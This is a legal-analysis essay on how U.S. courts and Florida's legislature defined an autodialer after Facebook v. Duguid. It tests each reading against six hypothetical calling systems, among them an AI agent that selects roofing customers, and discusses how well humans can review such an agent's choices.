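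She conceded that it is odd in everyday speech to talk of storing numbers with a generator, but thought it less odd as a technical matter, given the patents of the period for machines that stored numbers for later calls. She did not respond to the argument from the consent exception, which had persuaded the Ninth and Sixth Circuits. She mentioned consent only as evidence of Congress's general concern for privacy, which she thought could not broaden a precise definition.

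Duguid's last argument was that the Court's reading would make the law obsolete. He called number generators a "senescent technology" and warned of a torrent of robocalls. Because callers adapt, he argued, the act should adapt too, and the test should be whether a device can dial without human intervention. Sotomayor answered that the separate ban on artificial and recorded voices would remain in force. Otherwise, she wrote, Duguid's quarrel was with Congress, which had not defined an autodialer "as malleably as he would have liked". Number generators, and perhaps the act itself, might be outdated, but the Court had to apply the words Congress wrote.

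Moore had treated new technology differently in *Allan*. She granted that "Big Data" may not have been on anyone's mind in 1991, but thought Congress had meant to restrict automated calls themselves, whatever machinery made them. She cited a Supreme Court decision from the previous month, which held that a court may not refuse to apply a statute's plain terms because the result is unexpected. Sotomayor could have accepted that principle, since she and Moore disagreed about what the terms meant. A court that reads a definition as tied to one mechanism cannot extend it to a later one.

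Shanor writes in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that the decision left companies free to use predictive dialers on targeted customers, including dialers that draw on the huge amounts of consumer data now available, provided they use no artificial or recorded voice. Senator Ed Markey, who co-wrote the act, called the ruling disastrous and said Congress had intended to ban dialing from a database. The Eleventh Circuit had cited a statement he made at a 1991 hearing as support for the narrow reading. In July 2025, nine years after Duran texted the nightclub, the Second Circuit set aside the judgment in *Duran v. La Boom Disco, Inc* (2025) and sent the case back to the trial court to decide in line with the Facebook decision.

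### Rhinos, giraffes and the rule about series

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result and much of the reasoning, but objected to treating the series-qualifier canon as a rule of grammar. He listed ordinary sentences that break it. In a ban on hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet", for example, readers apply the neck length only to giraffes. He argued that the homework example works only because readers know that teachers want students to do their homework. If "complete" were replaced with "lose" or "incinerate", readers would apply the phrase about websites only to "check". He suggested searching a large database of English prose to find out how often writers follow the canon. He worried that treating it as a rule would lead lower courts to reduce interpretation to "a series of if-then computations".

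Sotomayor replied in a footnote that the usefulness of canons depends on context, and that the grammar of Alito's examples differed from that of the statute. She had taken the canon from a treatise by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, who also argued Duguid's case. *Justice Alito Pokes Justice Sotomayor Over Canons of Construction*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that Garner lost unanimously and that both opinions cited his book against him.

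A few months later, Crews (2021) tested the canon against formal linguistics and its own history in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, and concluded that Alito was right to doubt it. Crews, an FCC lawyer writing in his personal capacity, found that the canon does not necessarily describe how people use or understand English. He also found that American courts had borrowed a much more modest principle from England, that a single case in the 1920s had distorted it, and that the modern version revised that case without justification.

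Alito's approach is hard to reconcile with the result he accepted. If the sense of a sentence decides what a phrase modifies, "store" goes with "number generator" about as badly as "incinerate" goes with homework-help websites, and Duguid's case rested on that mismatch. Without the canon, the comma, the shared object, the smartphones and the old patents still support the holding. Those are good reasons to prefer the narrow reading, but they hardly amount to the "clear commands" Sotomayor found in the text.

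### The six systems under the holding

The table compares the two readings on the six test systems, assuming that none contains an unused number generator like the one in Navient's database.

| System | Source of the numbers | Broad reading | Supreme Court's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random dialer of 1991 | Number generator | Autodialer | Autodialer |
| 2. Predictive dialer | Operator's list | Autodialer | Not an autodialer |
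| 3. Click-to-call system | Operator's list | Depends on whether the click makes the call manual | Not an autodialer |
| 4. Scheduled text campaign | Operator's list | Autodialer | Not an autodialer |
| 5. Alert on an event | Users who sign up | Autodialer | Not an autodialer |
| 6. AI agent seeking customers | The agent's own searches | Autodialer | Not an autodialer |

Only the random dialer clearly qualifies as an autodialer. The roofing company's agent finds numbers that already exist, so it copies them and has no need to generate any. Apart from the random dialer, this agent leaves the operator the least say over whom it contacts, yet it gets the same treatment as an office program that waits for an employee to click.

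Two technical arguments might still bring an AI agent within the autodialer definition. The first relies on the agent's capacity, and it fails wherever courts follow *Panzarella* unless the agent actually generates the number it calls. The second relies on how AI language models write. They usually produce text in small pieces, using a random number generator to pick each piece from a weighted set of likely continuations. So when an agent writes out the phone number it is about to call, a random number generator has helped produce it. A court would probably reject this argument, because when a model copies a number, the weights favor the correct digits so strongly that the result nearly always matches the source. The operator could also defeat the argument by setting the model to choose the likeliest continuation every time. The agent would contact much the same people under either setting,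 and they could not tell which one was in use.

Neither argument concerns the troubling fact that the agent decides whom to bother. In 1991 a number generator was a fair proxy for that problem. If a machine made up a number, nobody had chosen the person who answered or checked whether the line belonged to a hospital, so Congress could catch both faults by naming the mechanism. An agent can have the first fault without the second, because it chooses people without its operator's involvement but does so for a reason. Leaving the agent out would be sensible if the ban's only purpose were to protect emergency lines and blocks of office numbers from accidental calls.

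Congress also wanted to spare people the nuisance of unwanted calls, but the definition misses cases it might have been expected to cover. Before analyzing the definition's grammar, Barrett had to decide whether Gadelhak had suffered any real harm. She found that unwanted texts intrude on a person's peace and quiet in the way Congress meant to prevent. She then held that the system that sent them was outside the definition because the numbers came from a customer database.

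The broad reading would have covered the agent because it texts stored numbers, whether or not it selects its own targets. In *Marks* an employee picked the recipients by hand. In *Allan* an automated process decided each day which borrowers to call, based on what they owed, how late they were and when the company had last contacted them, and a person set up the day's campaigns from the result. That process was much closer to an agent than the gym's in *Marks*, yet Moore mentioned it only as background, because all that mattered to her was that the numbers came from storage. Had Duguid won, the roofing company would have faced the same liability whether its agent assembled the list unsupervised or an employee compiled it. Since he lost, it faces no autodialer liability in either case. A homeowner who gets a text from the agent about her leaking roof has no autodialer claim, though she would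 have one if a machine had generated her number at random.

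## Human intervention: how much human action makes a call manual

Judges who held that an autodialer could work from a stored list had to explain why an ordinary phone, which also dials stored numbers, was not an autodialer. Many relied on human intervention, reasoning that equipment isn't automatic if a person does enough to place the call, wherever the numbers came from. Defendants also liked this test, because someone in their office had nearly always pressed a button.

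The phrase "human intervention" appears nowhere in the statute. A 1991 House report used it to make a point about expense, remarking that autodialers let advertisers deliver their message "without incurring the normal cost of human intervention", a passage the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Marks*, the gym case. The FCC turned the phrase into a legal test in 2003 to bring predictive dialers within the law. It said that the basic function of an autodialer was to dial numbers without human intervention, which a machine working through a list plainly does. The agency reasoned that Congress had been worried about the growing number of automated calls and would not have wanted to exempt a machine that dials thousands of numbers merely because someone gave it a list. It repeated the phrase in 2012.

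Human intervention was first a reason to count machines as autodialers. Companies then turned the argument around, saying that if an autodialer dials without human intervention, a system that needs some can't be one. The FCC never said how much intervention was enough, and in 2015 it left the question to be decided case by case. Phillips (2015), in *Definition of an Autodialer a Question for the Jury*, described an early case in which a federal court in southern California refused Yahoo's request to throw out a suit over a welcome text from its messaging service, because a reasonable jury could find that an autodialer had sent it.

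A company can't know before sending a text how a jury would decide, and earlier rulings gave little guidance. One court held that EZ Texting, a web platform for sending texts in bulk, was not an autodialer because a person had to operate it, according to The National Law Review's *Court Holds Web-Based Texting Platform is Not an ATDS*. In 2020 the Second Circuit held that the same platform was an autodialer.

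### One button for each call, or one for hundreds

Three appeals courts applied the test to systems that people operated in different ways. In *Marks*, a Crunch employee had chosen the recipients and scheduled the texts. Crunch argued that equipment is automatic only if it runs with no human intervention at all. Judge Ikuta answered that "automatic" in "automatic telephone dialing system" describes the dialing, and that someone always has to switch a machine on. She cited 1991 testimony about a magazine pitch that told autodialer buyers they could come home from work and turn on the machine like a radio. Crunch did not dispute that the platform dialed by itself once an employee had scheduled a campaign, so the employee's earlier work did not make the dialing manual. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether Crunch owed Marks anything.

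In *Glasser*, the Eleventh Circuit considered a Hilton system that required an employee to start each call. Each week a marketing team set criteria for the customers it wanted to reach. Software picked out the matching records and sent the phone numbers to employees, who saw each number on a screen beside a button labeled "make call". When an employee pressed the button, the system dialed the number and connected anyone who answered to a sales agent. Melanie Glasser received thirteen of these calls.

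Judge Sutton held that Hilton's system was not an autodialer, and that it would not have been one even if the law covered stored lists, because "an employee's choice initiates every call". Glasser had argued that the employees' part was too trivial to matter. Sutton thought it went well beyond switching on a machine, and he wrote that the employees did everything except press the numbers on a phone. That overstates their part, since by his own account the software had found the customers. Judge Martin disagreed with him about whether the law covered stored lists, and would have counted the student loan servicer's equipment as an autodialer, but she agreed that the employees' role kept Hilton's system from being one.

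The nightclub in *Duran* had uploaded its list to two texting platforms, one of them EZ Texting. It relied on the fact that a person had supplied the message, chosen when to send it and started the sending. The trial judge thought the choice of time was decisive because the FCC's 2003 order had called timing the main feature of a predictive dialer's software. She concluded that a system is manual if a person decides when the messages go out.

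On appeal, Judge Cabranes of the Second Circuit called this reasoning anachronistic because the statute predates the use of predictive dialers and many early autodialers couldn't choose when to call. He relied instead on the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines dialing as entering digits to make a call. In his view, tapping a friend's name counts as dialing, but someone who clicks "send" for a whole campaign only tells the software to dial and is "one step removed" from dialing. If that click were enough to make the calls manual, it would be hard to imagine any automatic system, since someone always has to start it.

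Cabranes therefore required a person to enter the number, or do something equivalent, for each message. He did not say whether a click for each message would be equivalent, as The National Law Review's *Second Circuit Goes Against the Tide* pointed out. The Supreme Court vacated his ruling in 2021 because of its stored-list holding, so it no longer binds anyone, but it is the most careful attempt by an appeals court to say what the human has to do.

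Two months after *Duran*, the FCC ruled on peer-to-peer texting, in which a school, charity or campaign group has a person send each message separately, usually with a single click. The sender can use a prepared script, edit it or write something else. In 2018 the P2P Alliance, a coalition of companies and groups that supply or use these platforms, had asked the FCC to confirm that the autodialer rules don't apply to the platforms. The NAACP and Vote.org supported the request. The National Consumer Law Center and other groups opposed it, arguing that the platforms send so many texts so quickly that the individual's involvement is "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless".

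The FCC's *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020), issued by the head of its consumer bureau, conditionally granted the request. It ruled that the number of messages is irrelevant and that a platform falls outside the autodialer definition if it cannot send a text "without a person actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one". Because the condition depends on what the platform can do, a platform with a "send to all" function that nobody uses might fail it. The bureau did not decide whether any platform met the condition, because it had too little evidence of how they worked. It also did not explain whether pressing "send" beside a number that the software has filled in counts as dialing that number, which was the substance of the objection.

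The consumer groups also warned that telemarketers would switch to these platforms to get around the law. The bureau replied that Congress never meant to stop every kind of call, and that a caller who doesn't use an autodialer is by definition not evading a law about autodialers. That reply works only if the platforms have already been shown not to be autodialers. In July, six groups applied for review of the ruling, according to Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2020).

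Callers thought the ruling could apply more widely. JD Supra's *FCC Addresses TCPA ATDS Definition in Win for P2P Texting Platforms* suggests it would also help systems such as LiveVox HCI, in which software identifies the numbers, takes them from a stored list and queues them, and a worker launches each call with a mouse click.

### Three things the courts ran together

"Human intervention" can refer to several facts about a system, and the decisions seldom distinguish between them. One is which of the five steps a person performs: setting the goal, setting the criteria, compiling the list, choosing whom to call next and when, or dialing. Another is how many targets a single human act covers. A third is whether the person could have left somebody out or refused to place a call. The table compares the four systems on these points.

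| System | What people did | Targets covered by one act | Could they leave someone out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (*Marks*) | Picked recipients, wrote the text, set the time | The whole campaign | Yes, when picking recipients | Automatic |
| Nightclub (*Duran*) | Supplied the list and the text, chose the time, clicked "send" | Hundreds | Yes, when preparing the list | Automatic |
| Hilton (*Glasser*) | Set criteria, then clicked for each number | One | Possibly; the opinion mentions a review but no refusals | Manual |
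| Peer-to-peer texting | Sent each message, with freedom to reword it | One | The FCC did not consider this | Manual, if it works as described |

The results follow the third column. A system is manual if one act covers one target and automatic if it covers many. The second and fourth columns show how much say people had over whom the system contacted, and if anything, more say went with systems being treated as automatic. An employee of the gym chose each recipient, and the court held that the gym's system could be an autodialer, whereas software chose the customers at Hilton, and the court in that case held that the system was manual.

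That makes some sense if the only question is whether a machine did the dialing. Congress regulated a "dialing system", so judges looked at the last of the five steps and asked who had performed it. But Sutton called the clicks "meaningful human interaction" and described the employee's part as a choice, which suggests he thought the employee exercised some judgment over the call. His account of Hilton's system, in which the employee saw a phone number and a button, doesn't show what that judgment could have been about.

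Even the simple rule leaves some batches of calls unclassified. Sutton wrote that a smartphone has not dialed automatically when its owner tells it to call a contact "(or several contacts)", while Cabranes had in mind lists of hundreds or thousands. Neither said how to classify the calls when an employee ticks twenty names and clicks once, and a company that wanted to keep its calls manual could experiment with the size of the batch.

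Of the six test systems, the random dialer, the predictive dialer and the scheduled campaign are automatic under this rule, because a person starts them and they then dial many numbers. Click-to-call is manual. The event alert is harder to classify because each text follows a human act, a login attempt, but the person logging in doesn't work for Facebook and may not know that a text will go out or who will receive it. Cabranes would presumably call that automatic, since nobody enters a number. The AI agent that finds its own customers is also automatic, unless its operator adds an employee who clicks on each name.

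### The footnote in the Facebook case

According to the law firm Benesch's summary of the decision, Noah Duguid's lawyers used the human-intervention test to answer the objection that his reading of the statute would cover ordinary smartphones. Justice Sotomayor rejected the test in a footnote. She wrote that all devices need some human intervention, such as programming a cell phone to reply automatically to texts that arrive in "do not disturb" mode or commanding a computer program to produce and dial numbers at random. She declined to make courts decide "how much automation is too much" because she thought the line would be too hard to draw.

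In each example, one human act leads to messages that no human sends individually, so a rule that counts acts per message would treat the driver's phone and the random dialer of 1991 alike. The driver's phone differs in that it replies only to people who texted first, but that has nothing to do with how much the driver did. Judge Martin had tried to address the same concern in *Glasser* by pointing out that an automatic reply doesn't dial several numbers simultaneously. By that reasoning, a scheduled campaign that sent its texts one after another might not count as autodialing either.

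Lawyers who defend callers were pleased. In *FACEBOOK IS OUT!*, a commentary published on the day of the decision, Troutman wrote that the human intervention test had been too vague to be of much use to them and existed "solely in the eye of the beholder". He also wrote that the courts made it up in response to the FCC's 2015 order. The FCC had in fact used the phrase "human intervention" since 2003, though he is right that it isn't in the statute.

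Sotomayor had good reasons to refuse the human intervention test. Damages start at $500 a message, so a business needs to know before it sends anything whether the law treats its system as an autodialer. It couldn't know that under a test that had produced opposite results for EZ Texting. She also didn't need the test, because requiring a number generator already excluded ordinary phones.

But the footnote makes the line sound harder to draw than it had been. Counting how many targets one act covers is easy, except when batches are small, and it explains every result in the table. That count, though, has little to do with control. A line based on whether a person really decided whom to contact would be better but difficult to draw in the way Sotomayor feared, because a court would have to find out what the employee saw, how long she had and whether she was free to say no. No appeals court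 had tried to draw that second line before 2021.

After the Supreme Court's footnote in Facebook v. Duguid (2021), courts had little reason to decide how much human intervention makes a call manual. Though flawed, the human intervention test was the only part of the autodialer debate that concerned who controls a call. The number-generator requirement concerns where the numbers come from, and capacity concerns what the equipment can do. Since 2021, a Hilton employee who studies each record before calling and a predictive dialer that runs through the same records have had the same legal status, so courts don't need to ask which one is involved.

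Lower courts did not drop the test at once. Troutman Pepper (2021), in an article about a medical company's successful defense of its texts, reported that evidence of "consistent and repeated human intervention" still influenced federal courts, possibly because the footnote left the word "automatic" in the statute. The D.C. Circuit had observed in 2018 that "auto" seems to imply dialing that isn't manual, and a company that can show both a stored list and a click for every text has two defenses. The second defense would now decide a case only if the system contained a number generator and also needed a click for each call.

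### Four hundred clicks an hour

Suppose a call center employee clicks "make call" 400 times an hour, which gives her nine seconds for each number. If her screen shows only the number, as Hilton's did according to Sutton's description, more time would not give her a basis for deciding whether to call, because apart from the area code she could learn almost nothing from the number about the person who will answer. Her click is necessary for the call but has no influence on who gets one.

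Requiring a click still limits the number of calls. If an employee earns $18 an hour and clicks 400 times an hour, each click costs four and a half cents, an expense that the House report said autodialers had removed. The limit is much stronger when the employee who clicks also does the talking. She can't start a call while she is still on the last one, so nobody who answers hears silence, and the company can't call more people than its staff can speak to. Hilton's system connected whoever answered to a sales agent, so the person who clicked didn't have to be the one who talked, and some of that protection may have been lost. In peer-to-peer texting, no conversation slows the sender, so a volunteer who taps once every three seconds sends 1,200 texts an hour.

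A law aimed at the volume of calls could therefore reasonably treat a call as manual when a person clicks to place it, even without thinking. The roofing company's AI agent raises a different problem, because a person needs to check its choice of people, and a click is poor evidence that anyone did.

Suppose the agent presents 300 homeowners each morning and an employee presses "approve all". One act covers 300 targets, so the calls are automatic by the reasoning in *Duran*. If the company replaces that button with 300 separate ones, each approval launches one call, and the system is manual under *Glasser*. An employee who finishes in ten minutes spends two seconds on each homeowner. The legal result changes even though the agent has chosen the same 300 people and she knows no more about them than before.

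Psychological research on how well people check a machine's work gives little reason to hope that adding more buttons will help. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was usually, but not always, right. Participants with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its mistaken advice even when it contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments.

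Rare errors are easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a target object in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. An agent that is right about 297 of its 300 homeowners would give its reviewer errors at that lower rate. Reading a list of names is a different task from searching a picture, so the figures won't carry over, but reviewers probably also miss more errors when errors are rare, because someone who has approved 200 good names in a row has stopped expecting a bad one.

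Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise software and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green also argued that such policies can make matters worse by making faulty systems seem legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. The same requirement would suit a company that says a person, not its AI agent, chose whom to call.

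### When approval is a decision

A reviewer's approval of a target is a decision only if she could have refused it. To do that, she has to see why the agent proposed this homeowner, for example that a hailstorm hit the street in May and the roof is twenty years old, and have enough time to read the explanation. She also needs permission to say no, which she doesn't really have if her pay depends on how many names she approves. Hilton's employees might have had that permission, but they saw only a phone number, so they had no reason to refuse.

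Records of how often an employee rejects the agent's choices don't clearly show whether she is checking them. If she approves 299 of 300 names, she may be careless, or the agent may have chosen well. One way to tell is to plant errors in the list, as airports do when software adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners check. The company could add a homeowner who has asked it not to call, a hospice and a house that burned down last year, and see how many she catches. If she misses all three, her approval of the other 297 is weak evidence that she checked them, even if she approved each one separately.

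A person can also control the agent without looking at every name. A manager might spend twenty minutes reading the agent's criteria and checking thirty of the homeowners it found, then tell it to drop anyone it found only because they had complained online about a leak. She then approves the remaining 300 in one act. A court counting clicks would call the result automatic, even though she had far more influence over who gets a call than the employee who clicked 300 times. Counting targets per act therefore ranks the two in the wrong order. The gym employee in *Marks* was in much the same position as the manager.

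Her approval no longer applies once the criteria change. If the agent decides after twenty calls that landlords are better prospects and rebuilds the list, nobody has approved calling landlords. The operator would have to prevent the agent from changing its criteria or make it ask first. Asking takes time, and if it happens twenty times a day, the manager will start approving the changes the way the employee approved the names.

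Sotomayor's objection applies here too, because judges would have to decide whether two seconds, or ten, is long enough to consider a homeowner. This is less of a problem if the law doesn't make the person who got the call bear the uncertainty. The presumption for missing logs could also apply here, so that the operator would have to prove that a person chose the target, using records of what the reviewer saw, how long she took, which targets she rejected and whether she caught planted errors. The platform or an outside auditor would have to choose those errors, because an operator might plant ones that nobody could miss, such as a fire station in a list of homeowners.

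## Picking from a list: is selecting a target the same as producing it?

After the Supreme Court declined to measure human intervention, people suing over calls from customer lists needed another way to show that the equipment was automatic. Many relied on footnote 7 of the same opinion.

Justice Sotomayor wrote that footnote to answer Duguid's objection that her reading made the word "store" redundant. She gave the example of an autodialer that might use a random number generator to decide "the order in which to pick phone numbers from a preproduced list" and then store those numbers to dial later. She took the example from a brief by PACE, the telemarketers' trade association. She added that even if storing and producing often overlap, Congress may have named both to be safe.

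On its own, the example describes an ordinary practice. Software that works through a customer list has to take the names in some order, which a programmer can set by shuffling the records or by numbering them and counting upward. Standard dialers commonly use number generators to arrange their calling campaigns, according to *Huge TCPA ATDS Win* (2024), a post on TCPAWorld, a blog about these lawsuits. The Supreme Court had held that an autodialer must use a number generator either to store phone numbers or to produce them. If arranging a list counted as storing, companies would again owe $500 or more for each unwanted message to a number on it.

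Most of the early suits that relied on the footnote concerned predictive dialers, according to Troutman Pepper's *Eighth Circuit Holds Text System That Randomly Selects Phone Numbers From Database* (2022). David Borden had sued over insurance texts before the Facebook decision and amended his complaint after it, according to Klein Moynihan Turco's *TCPA footnote 7*.

### How the software went through three lists

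In *Beal v. Outfield Brew House, LLC* (March 2022), the Eighth Circuit decided combined suits over promotional texts from two bars. Employees of both bars typed customers' names and numbers into the database of a program called Txt Live. To send a promotion, an employee filtered the customers, chose how many should get the message, wrote it and hit "send", according to Burr & Forman's *Eighth Circuit Holds Promotional Text Messages Not Sent by ATDS* (2022). Txt Live then put the matching customers in random order and texted the ones at the top.

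Suppose 2,000 customers pass the filter and the employee asks for 500 recipients. Each customer has a one in four chance of getting a text, and the employee doesn't know who will. The random number generator determines which customers the bar texts, though it doesn't make up any phone numbers.

eFinancial's software did less than that. Borden had looked for a life insurance quote on Progressive's website, where small, light type told him that by continuing he agreed to offers from eFinancial, including autodialed ones. He bought nothing, and the texts began. Borden alleged that the system gave each customer record an identifying number from a sequential generator and sent texts in an order based on how many days had passed since the customer filled out the form (Lee, 2022, *Borden v. eFinancial, LLC*). eFinancial could adjust that schedule. By Borden's account, the software set the timing,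 but he did not allege that it chose some customers over others.

Marina Soliman had signed up for Subway's offers by texting a code from an advertisement. In December 2016 she replied "STOP" to a text about free chips and received a message confirming that Subway would send no more alerts. Another offer arrived four days later. She alleged that Mobivity, the company Subway hired to send its texts, used a random or sequential number generator to pick which number on the stored list to dial next. The Second Circuit ruled against her two to one in *Soliman v. Subway Franchisee Advertising Fund Trust, Ltd* in May 2024, with the opinion by Chin (2024).

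The plaintiffs lost in all three courts. Chin counted the Third Circuit on the same side because of *Panzarella*, the student loan case, although that court based its decision on the ban, not the definition.

### Why picking is not producing

In *Beal*, the Eighth Circuit focused on the verb "produce". The plaintiffs cited dictionaries that define it as "select" or "bring forth", and people do use it that way, as when a lawyer produces a witness. But in the statute a number generator does the producing, and the court wrote that "a generator produces by generating" (quoted in Mintz's *TCPA Litigation Update*, 2022). A password generator makes a new password instead of looking for an existing one. The court compared Txt Live to a person shuffling a deck of cards, which reorders the cards without adding any.

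Lee focused on the word "number", which appears three times in the definition, in "telephone numbers to be called", "number generator" and "dial such numbers". The first and last must mean phone numbers, because those are the only numbers people dial. He thought it unlikely that Congress had switched to another meaning in between and made a "confusion sandwich". On his reading, the generator must generate phone numbers, and generating an identifying number for a customer record doesn't qualify. Chin agreed and pointed to other parts of the act, such as the rules for the do-not-call list, where Congress wrote "numbers" as shorthand for telephone numbers.

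Both judges also relied on the dangers that Congress described in 1991. A list of people who asked for insurance quotes is unlikely to include a fire station, and calling it in order is unlikely to reach a block of consecutive lines in one office.

The remaining argument relied on the footnote, and Lee said Borden had taken a snippet of it out of context. He noted that the Supreme Court had described the dispute as whether an autodialer must be able to generate phone numbers, and that the prepared list in PACE's brief consisted of numbers that a generator had made. Chin went further and wrote that even if the footnote supported Soliman, the main text of the Supreme Court's opinion would prevail over a stray example.

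### What "store" is for

In *Brickman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2022), decided five weeks after *Borden*, another Ninth Circuit panel considered birthday announcements that Facebook had texted to people. Judges Gilman and VanDyke both accepted that *Borden* decided the case. Gilman's majority opinion endorsed *Borden*'s reasoning, but VanDyke, who also voted for the company, thought it was wrong and made the best argument against it.

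VanDyke compared a random number generator to a wood lathe. If instructions for building a wooden chair call for a wood lathe, nobody takes that to mean a lathe that can make only chairs. Likewise, a random number generator can make phone numbers, zip codes or positions in a queue. He noted that Sotomayor had used the term this way herself, since the generator in her example determines an order and doesn't make phone numbers.

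The drafting history gives this some support. *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (Iorio, Frascella and McBrien, 2024) reports that a House bill of January 1989 used the phrase "numbers to be called", which had become "telephone numbers to be called" by March 1991. Whoever added "telephone" there could also have added it before "number generator". The evidence is weak because a drafter who thought the meaning obvious would also have left the word out.

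VanDyke's second point is harder to answer. If the generator has to make phone numbers, "store" is redundant again, and Sotomayor wrote the footnote to avoid that result. In her example, "store" adds meaning only if the machine can arrange numbers it didn't make, so VanDyke thought the source of the list didn't matter.

Lee's holding can't accommodate Sotomayor's example, even on his account of PACE's brief. Suppose one machine makes up a thousand phone numbers and a second machine loads them, picks from them at random and stores the result. The second machine has stored numbers using a generator but has produced none, so "store" adds something to "produce" even though every number on the list was made up. But Lee held that an autodialer must itself generate the numbers it dials, which excludes the second machine. A court could treat the two machines as one system, as the FCC did with the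 beauty salon's two suppliers, but the combined system would then produce the numbers, and "store" would again add nothing.

VanDyke has the better reading of the footnote, but adopting it would undo most of the decision that contains it. Software very commonly handles a list by counting through its records, and under his reading a program that does this to call people automatically would be an autodialer. VanDyke answered that ordinary phones would still be excluded, because they don't arrange numbers in random or sequential order and then call through them unaided. He is probably right about phones, but predictive dialers and scheduled text campaigns would be covered again if their programmers used a counter or a shuffle. A company could try to avoid coverage by sorting its customers by surname, which would change nothing for the people it texts.

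Nardacci (2024), the lone dissenter in the Subway case, followed VanDyke on both points and revived the argument from *Marks* that the consent exception makes sense only if an autodialer can dial a list. Iorio and colleagues supported her in urging the full Second Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that no business would generate random numbers and check each one against its list of consenting customers, because dialing by hand would be faster.

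They are probably wrong about the speed, though they are right that it would be an absurd way to read a list the business already has. An area code has about eight million possible numbers, so a business with 10,000 consenting customers in one area code would find a customer about once every 800 tries. A computer can make 800 comparisons in far less time than a person needs to dial once.

The argument over lists is still unsettled in some places. Chin cited two federal trial courts that accepted the footnote theory, one in Texas in 2021 and one in Colorado in 2023. Neither state is in a circuit he listed as having ruled on the theory.

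Neither reading depends on whether the software chose the person it contacted. In *Beal* the generator determined who got a text, and in *Borden* it determined only when, yet the appeals courts treated the two systems alike, and VanDyke would have too. The roofing company's AI agent might rank homeowners by how badly they seem to need a roof, which is neither random nor sequential. Its software would then probably number the ranked names and work down the list. On VanDyke's reading, that numbering could make the agent an autodialer, and the judgment behind the ranking would be irrelevant.

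### Florida's "or" and "and"

Florida's legislature explicitly included selection in its law. Since July 2021, three months after the Facebook decision, the Florida Telephone Solicitation Act has required written consent for certain automated sales calls and let recipients sue for $500 a call, or up to three times that if the caller acted willfully. The 2021 version applied to voice calls and texts involving "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers".

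This wording avoided the argument about generators. The Eighth Circuit had rejected the claims of the bars' customers because selecting is different from generating, but under Florida's law selecting was enough. The law said "or", so a system that only dialed was covered too. Read literally, the law covered a salesperson who dialed every digit by hand if a program had chosen which customers she should call that day. The legislature did not define "automated" or "selection".

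A wave of class actions followed, many over marketing texts. In *Turizo v. Subway Franchisee Advertising Fund Trust*, where Subway was again a defendant, a federal judge in southern Florida rejected its constitutional objections in 2022 and let the suit go ahead. Early rulings like this mostly addressed whether the law was valid and whether the plaintiff had alleged enough about the software. They did little to settle what "selection" means. Plaintiffs seldom needed to know, because the statute said "or" and almost any bulk texting program dials automatically.

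In May 2023 Florida changed "selection or dialing" to "selection and dialing". It also limited the rule to unsolicited calls and required people who get unwanted texts to reply "STOP" and wait 15 days before suing. The changes applied to pending class actions that no judge had certified, presumably most of them, since the law was less than two years old. The surge of new suits subsided, but the "STOP" requirement may have contributed as much as the change from "or" to "and", because a company that honors the reply can avoid a suit however its software selects or dials numbers.

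The table applies both versions to the six test systems, assuming each is used to sell something to people who haven't given written consent.

| System | "Selection or dialing" (2021) | "Selection and dialing" (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random dialer of 1991 | Covered | Covered |
| 2. Predictive dialer | Covered | Only if taking the next number from a list is selection |
| 3. Click-to-call system | If the software chooses the records, or if dialing after a click is automated | Only if both are true |
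| 4. Scheduled text campaign | Covered | Not if an employee picked the recipients |
| 5. Alert on an event | Covered | Only if matching an event to a user is selection |
| 6. AI agent seeking customers | Covered | Covered |

The 2021 version covers nearly everything, so it doesn't distinguish the agent from a gym's weekly promotion. The 2023 version comes closer. It is the first rule considered so far that covers the agent because software both chose the people and contacted them. Whether it distinguishes the agent from the other list-based systems depends on a word nobody has defined.

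"And" also makes it easy for an operator to avoid the consent requirement. The roofing company could let its agent choose the homeowners and pay someone to dial them by hand. It would not need consent, because no automated system did the dialing. Under "or", it would have needed consent because the agent chose the homeowners. The company might also pass the agent's list to an ordinary dialer and argue that neither system did both jobs. A Florida judge could treat the two as one system, but would not have to follow the FCC's ruling about the beauty salon, which interprets a different statute.

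Oklahoma copied Florida's original wording in 2022 and kept "or" when Florida dropped it. Maryland's legislature adopted "or" in spring 2023, as Florida was dropping it, in a law that took effect in January 2024. A company texting customers in all three states then had to plan for the broader wording.

### Setting the criteria and applying them

Florida's amended law requires deciding what counts as selection when a person and a program share the work, as they do with Txt Live. If finding the customers who match an employee's filter is selection, the program selected even when everyone who matched got a text. If the employee made the selection by choosing the filter, the program could select only through its shuffle, which affects who gets a text only when more people match than she wants to reach.

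If applying a person's criteria counted as selection, almost any database search would qualify. A shop owner who searches her computer for customers in one zip code who haven't ordered since June may get names she has never seen, but the computer has only applied her criteria. Mass marketing often begins with a search like that, so under that reading Florida's change from "or" to "and" would have achieved little.

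Suppose instead that a system counts as selecting only if it also sets the criteria. The law then doesn't cover the shop owner's search, eFinancial's schedule, or the automated process that picked each day's borrowers in *Allan*. It does cover the roofing company's agent, as long as the company tells the agent only to find customers. But the company could give the agent a criterion, such as "homeowners likely to need a new roof", and argue that the agent merely applied it.

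That criterion settles less than the shop owner's. Two programmers given her customer records and her instruction should produce the same names. Two agents told to find homeowners likely to need a new roof would probably produce different ones, because each would have to decide what makes a new roof likely. One might go by the age of the house and the other by complaints about leaks. The agent would therefore supply most of the criteria, even though the company wrote the instruction. An instruction to find houses with roofs over 20 years old in a town that had hail in May leaves the agent much less to decide, though it still has to work out where to find the age of a roof and what to do when two records disagree.

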